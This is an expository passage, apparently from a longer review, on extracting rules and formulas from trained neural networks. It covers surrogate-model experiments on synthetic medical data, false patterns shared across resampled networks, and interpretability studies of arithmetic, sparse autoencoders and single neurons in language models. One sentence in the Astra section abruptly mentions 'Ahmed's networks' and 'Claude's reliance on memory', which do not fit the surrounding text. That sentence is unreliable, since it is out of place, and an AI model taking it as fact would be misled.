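- **An interaction:** 1.6·s(l₅)·s(l₈), where s climbs steeply from 0 to 1 around a value of 5. Risk rises only if both values are high.

Other versions had one of these at half strength, or neither. The values were meaningless, so medical knowledge could not help find the relationship.

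Liu and Yang trained tanh networks of several sizes on these data and checked that each network had learned at least half of the planted effect. They asked Astra to explain a network and write a surrogate, a simple model that reproduces its outputs. The surrogate could contain straight-line terms, thresholds and products. They counted the planted relationship as recovered if its effect in the surrogate had the right sign and was at least half as strong as in the network. Astra worked either without tools or with a calculator, a program that runs numerical code. The calculator held the weights in some runs and gave only the network's predictions in others.

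| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 2,817 (three hidden layers) | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra was reliable only on the smallest of these networks. On a network with 3,457 weights, it found the interaction in one of three attempts, and its estimates ranged from no effect to 2.4 times the true strength. Astra said it could not do the calculations it had planned, so it had calculated the function's slope for one typical patient, with every laboratory value at 5. The slope was correct, but the rise starts at 6, so little can be learned about it from the slope at 5. Ahmed's networks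 were about 36 times as large as this one, which makes Claude's reliance on memory less surprising.

With the calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 attempts. The relationship's strength in its surrogates was 0.85 to 1.11 times that in the network, and the surrogates explained 88–98% of the variation in the network's outputs. Astra also produced no false positives in 21 attempts on networks with no planted relationship.

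Astra did not do measurably better with the weights than when it could only query the network, which is how the older pedagogical methods extract rules. This is plausible for a smooth function of 20 inputs, where a program can quickly test thousands of cases. Liu and Yang compare their result with Nusrat and Nusrat's study of radiotherapy-planning networks, in which a model with few queries and no calculator did worse than one that read the weights. They suggest that the amount of computation and querying matters more than whether the weights are visible. The counters that repeat after 10¹³ steps are an exception, because no realistic number of queries would reveal the cycle.

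Liu and Yang also tested whether Astra was reading the function or recognising a familiar pattern of numbers. They took two networks with 105 weights, reordered their hidden units and flipped the signs of half of them. Eight tanh units can be arranged in about 10 million such ways without changing the function. Astra, working without tools, found the same relationships as before and estimated their strengths at 2.44 and 1.71, compared with 2.35 and 1.72 for the original versions. For networks this small, a formula read from the weights can therefore be independent of their arrangement.

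### Faithful readings of false patterns

A formula that is faithful to the network can still be wrong about the patients. In another experiment, Liu and Yang lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, to imitate what happens if families take dying patients home and the hospital never records the deaths. The network learned to underestimate these women's risk, a false pattern much like the asthma rule for pneumonia.

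Astra found the affected group in all six attempts with the calculator, including three without the weights, by looking for patients whose predicted risk did not fit their other characteristics. An ordinary program that tried combinations of conditions also found the group, in less than a second, but it set the age limit at 70. Neither method could show from the network alone that the records were wrong, since the group might really have had a lower risk.

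Liu and Yang also tested whether comparing several networks could weed out false patterns. They drew three random resamples from a single cohort and trained a network on each. They then gave Astra all three networks together and asked it to report only the structure they shared.

When the data contained the threshold on l₃, all three networks shared that threshold and also a negative interaction between l₃ and l₁₀, with strengths of −0.55, −0.57 and −0.85. The networks predicted that patients with high values of both had 42–57% lower odds of dying than the two separate effects would imply. The formula that generated the data had no such interaction, and l₁₀ had no effect on death.

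A researcher could not have recognized the effect as false from its size. The planted interaction at half strength is about 0.8 on the same scale, so the false effect in one network was as large as a real one in other versions of the data. With real patients and no generating formula to check, a researcher would have had three networks showing the same plausible medical finding.

There are two likely reasons for the agreement. The first is that the networks learned from many of the same patients. Resamples like these draw patients at random and can include the same one more than once. If a resample is as large as the cohort, it contains about 63% of the cohort's patients, so a chance pattern in the cohort will tend to appear in all three.

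The second possible reason is that the networks had the same inductive bias. A tanh unit levels off as its input grows. If high values of l₃ and l₁₀ both push a unit upwards, each adds less when the other is high, which looks like a negative interaction. Liu and Yang also found negative interactions between l₃ and other laboratory values, and describe them as systematic in networks trained on the threshold data. This supports the second reason, although they did not test the two separately.

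Training each network on a new cohort would remove the overlap in patients but not the bias the networks share. To address that bias, researchers would also have to compare models of a different kind, such as equations fitted directly to the data. Networks that differ only in their random seed provide a weaker check than the resamples did, because they share all their training data.

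## What has been extracted from large networks

Researchers have extracted short programs or equations mostly from small networks that had each learned a single task. A large language model has billions of weights and learns thousands of skills from the same text, so researchers usually pick one skill and study how the model carries it out. Arithmetic is a good test case because the right formula is already known.

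### How language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers then fitted a formula to the models' internal activity for a number a:

activity for a = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

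C is a table of fitted constants, and T is the period, or how far one can count before returning to the same point on a circle. The formula places each number on a straight line and on four circles, which together make a kind of helix.

As in modular addition, each circle separates some numbers that another places close together or at the same point. The numbers 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with a period of 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with a period of 2, which only separates odd numbers from even ones.

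To test the formula on GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced its activity for that number with the formula's values for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. The rise was about 86% of that produced by the model's real activity for the right number, compared with 74% for a general-purpose compression of the same size. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the figures were 66% for the formula and 85% for the compression, so the formula leaves out some structure that the model uses for other tasks.

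The model still has to turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this step in GPT-J to hidden units in layers 14 to 18. They proposed that these units follow the clock procedure known from modular addition, but could not isolate the calculation itself. They therefore have a formula for how the models store numbers, but only a hypothesis about how the models add them.

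Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. They describe the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics". When Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68, for example, one hidden unit is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other units respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and their combined effect is enough for the model to choose it.

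About 200 units in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. A program matched 91% of these units to at least one type of heuristic. However, the researchers had chosen the types by looking at the units' activity, and a match required only about 60% overlap. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type should affect by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. This explanation is a list of thousands of approximate if-then rules, far longer than the rule for addition.

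The two accounts can be reconciled. A unit that is active whenever the sum ends in 4 follows a heuristic, but its activity also repeats with a period of 10, so it can be part of a trigonometric calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 such periodic units in one layer of Llama 3.1-8B, in clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a cluster, the units' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the circle.

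Switching off these 28 units cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other units in that layer cut it only to 86%. Removing just the two units for odd and even numbers made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers, as expected if the smallest circle sharpens the result.

The same units also help answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama represents the months in a circle, but it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only then converts 14 to February. Small networks trained on modular addition would instead work directly on a 12-month circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from month questions into ordinary sums, the model typically answered with the intermediate total, such as 14. Sometimes it answered 114, which has the same position as 14 on every one of the circles.

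This large network therefore has the sine and cosine features found in small networks, but it uses a different procedure. Someone who saw only the circle of months could easily have guessed the wrong formula. Feucht and colleagues studied one model in this detail and did not work out how it converts 14 to February.

There is better evidence that different models share the features. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including several that are not transformers. They also found these periods in counts of how often each number appears in text, most likely because people write round numbers more often. The shared pattern may therefore come from how people write rather than from arithmetic.

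Fu and colleagues also tested whether a weighted sum of a number's features could identify its last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM trained on the same text scored no better than chance, even though its period-10 signal was stronger. When they replaced the numbers in the training text with random ones drawn at the original frequencies, the transformer still showed the signal but scored at chance. So two models can show the same regularity even if only one represents it in a form that simple arithmetic could use.

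### How much training runs differ

These comparisons involve models with different designs and data. Researchers have to train the same model several times to find out how much the results depend on chance.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence implies the other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting values of a final layer and the order of the training examples. A rule that ignores word order completely could therefore describe some runs but not others.

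Newer studies that repeat the full training run have found more agreement, but they measure different things. *PolyPythias* found that training followed a similar course from all but a few seeds. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained a model with 3 million weights from four seeds. They measured how strongly each attention head promoted or suppressed each of many tokens, then drew a map that placed tokens with similar patterns close together. Numbers, spaces, the starts of words and repeated phrases each tended to fall in the same part of the map in all four models. The models seem to divide up their work in similar ways, but the map does not give a formula for what any part of a model does.

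How much the learned representations vary also depends on the task. Fu and colleagues trained models on addition from scratch and found that they learned circular representations of numbers when the answers took several tokens. When the answer was a single token, the representations varied with the optimiser, the method that adjusts the weights. A model has to calculate remainders to produce an answer of several tokens, but it can produce a single-token answer in several ways.

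### Sparse autoencoders

Rule extraction is hard in large networks partly because a hidden unit can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a unit in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction.

Two units can store three concepts this way, for example:

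- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit responds to all three, so its activity alone gives little information about which is present. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to recover the directions. It turns a layer's activity into a longer list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, then rebuilds the activity by adding up each feature's direction multiplied by its strength. Here it would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into a strength of 1 for the car feature and 0 for the other two. It is trained to rebuild the activity accurately from only a few features at a time.

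The result is a dictionary of concepts, without rules for combining them. People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. An autoencoder starts with random weights, so training it again on the same network may produce different features. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only about 30% of them when trained from different random starting weights.

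Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation based on the assumption that a model's activity is made up of "atomic" features, of which each input uses only a few. They prove that, under certain conditions, only one efficient dictionary exists, and any smaller one would need at least twice as many features for some inputs. They also prove that an autoencoder too small to hold every feature should find the most common ones first.

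This fits the results reported for different seeds, where 87% of features recurred with 4,096 features and 54.5% with 32,768. Although the share is lower in the larger autoencoder, the number of recurring features rises from about 3,600 to about 17,900. Peng and colleagues also found that about 70% of the features in the smaller size had matches in every larger size they trained, up to 131,072. 26–59% of features matched between autoencoders trained on different collections of text.

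Because the autoencoders were all applied to the same language models, these figures show how reliable the extraction method is, not whether separately trained language models share the features. A recurring feature can also reflect a pattern in the text that would appear even in the activations of a network with random weights.

### Reading single hidden units

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on single units too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Earlier comparisons had measured a layer's output after the units' contributions were mixed together. Measuring the units before mixing cut the number of parts needed about 100-fold. With a better way of scoring each unit's influence, about 200 units reproduced the behaviour almost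 perfectly, and single units did as well as autoencoder features. But the grammatical rule can be stated in one sentence, so 200 units are still a long description of it.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) goes further, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including the cat-and-car unit. In the image network where researchers first studied such units, almost no units in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer were. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of units in one language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis.

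*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found support for part of this view by looking at what units add to a model's output. One unit in Llama 3.1-8B is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for another about who wrote a Gospel. The inputs have nothing in common, but in both cases the unit promotes the name "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

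This matters for rule extraction because a hidden unit works like an if-then rule, with a condition that activates it and an effect on the output. Towell and Shavlik's method from the 1990s required every unit to have a recognisable meaning, and large models may come closer to meeting that requirement than researchers had assumed. But the John unit has a simple effect and a complicated condition, so only the effect half of its rule is easy to read. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a single fact usually involves many units, although most of them relate to the fact in some way.

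The number of rules may be a bigger obstacle. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes units as sparse and predictable. In its main test, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 units in each layer raised a language model's prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of units rose about twentyfold. The parts of larger models may therefore be easier to read, but the models may still need longer explanations.

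### What counts as symbolic

Another approach ignores the units and looks for rules in how the output depends on the input. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026) reports that many kinds of network can be rewritten as a small number of symbolic interactions. The method divides an input into about ten parts, such as words or patches of an image, then hides the parts in every possible combination and records the network's output each time.

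Suppose a network scores how positive a review is, and the review contains "not good". The score might be 0 with both words hidden, 2 with only "good" visible, −1 with only "not" visible, and −3 with both. Three terms reproduce these scores: 2 if "good" is visible, −1 if "not" is visible, and −4 if both are. The last term is an AND interaction. The method also uses OR interactions, which apply if at least one of several parts is visible.

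Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, and 1,024 AND terms can always match any network's output on them exactly. But far fewer terms are enough. On average, between 10 and 79 terms had a noticeable effect, depending on the model, and the 100 largest explained 99.7% of the variation in the output. Zhang and colleagues prove that few terms are needed if the output rises steadily and smoothly, on average, as more parts become visible. The proof also assumes that positive and negative terms don't cancel out too much, which they measured in real networks but did not derive.

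These terms are symbolic only in a narrow sense. Each set describes one input and its partly hidden versions, so a different input needs a new set. The terms also indicate only whether a part is visible, not what it contains. A term for "left eye and nose" in a photograph can show that a network uses those areas to detect glasses, but not how it recognises glasses there.

Some of the terms recur. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 terms covered 83% of the important terms in individual photographs. In each of two pairs of language models, the two models shared many terms for the same inputs, especially terms with one or two parts. Zhang and colleagues also compared networks of the same design trained on different data. More than 70% of the effect of single-part terms reappeared in the second network, compared with about 33% for terms with six parts. Similar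 networks therefore seem to agree more on which parts of an input matter than on how those parts combine, and a general formula would have to describe both.

### Learning from a model by inspecting it

In 2019, Evan Hubinger described *microscope AI*, a proposal by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. People would train a model to predict some part of the world, inspect it to see what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. If they could read the model's knowledge, they might not need to use the model for anything else. Supporters see this as safer than letting a powerful system act on its own.

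The full proposal would require understanding most of a model, which is still a long way off. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term effort to break models down completely towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The successes so far involve small pieces of knowledge from specialised models.

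The best-known case comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that strong players might not know:

1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse one, and searched for a direction in the network's activity that distinguished the two.
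2. They kept a direction only if it was teachable. A weaker version of the network had to choose better moves in new positions after training on examples of the concept.
3. They removed directions that activity from human games could explain about as well as activity from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new puzzles. All four did better the second time. Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The players learned the concepts from example positions. Nobody had to write down a rule for when a concept applies, and the players may not have been able to.

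Researchers have also extracted concepts from biological models. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, and found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind other molecules. Some features were active on proteins whose database entries lacked the matching label, which suggested that the entries were incomplete. Researchers at the Arc Institute and the company Goodfire used the same method on Evo 2, a model of DNA. One feature responded to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. The model had apparently learned the connection between the two, which biologists already knew about.

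A result from January 2026 is closer to a new discovery. Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. Other researchers can measure this predictive feature without the model, but it is not a formula for the disease and does not explain why the lengths differ. As with asthma and pneumonia, the pattern could come from how the data were collected, so it needs testing on patients from other sources.
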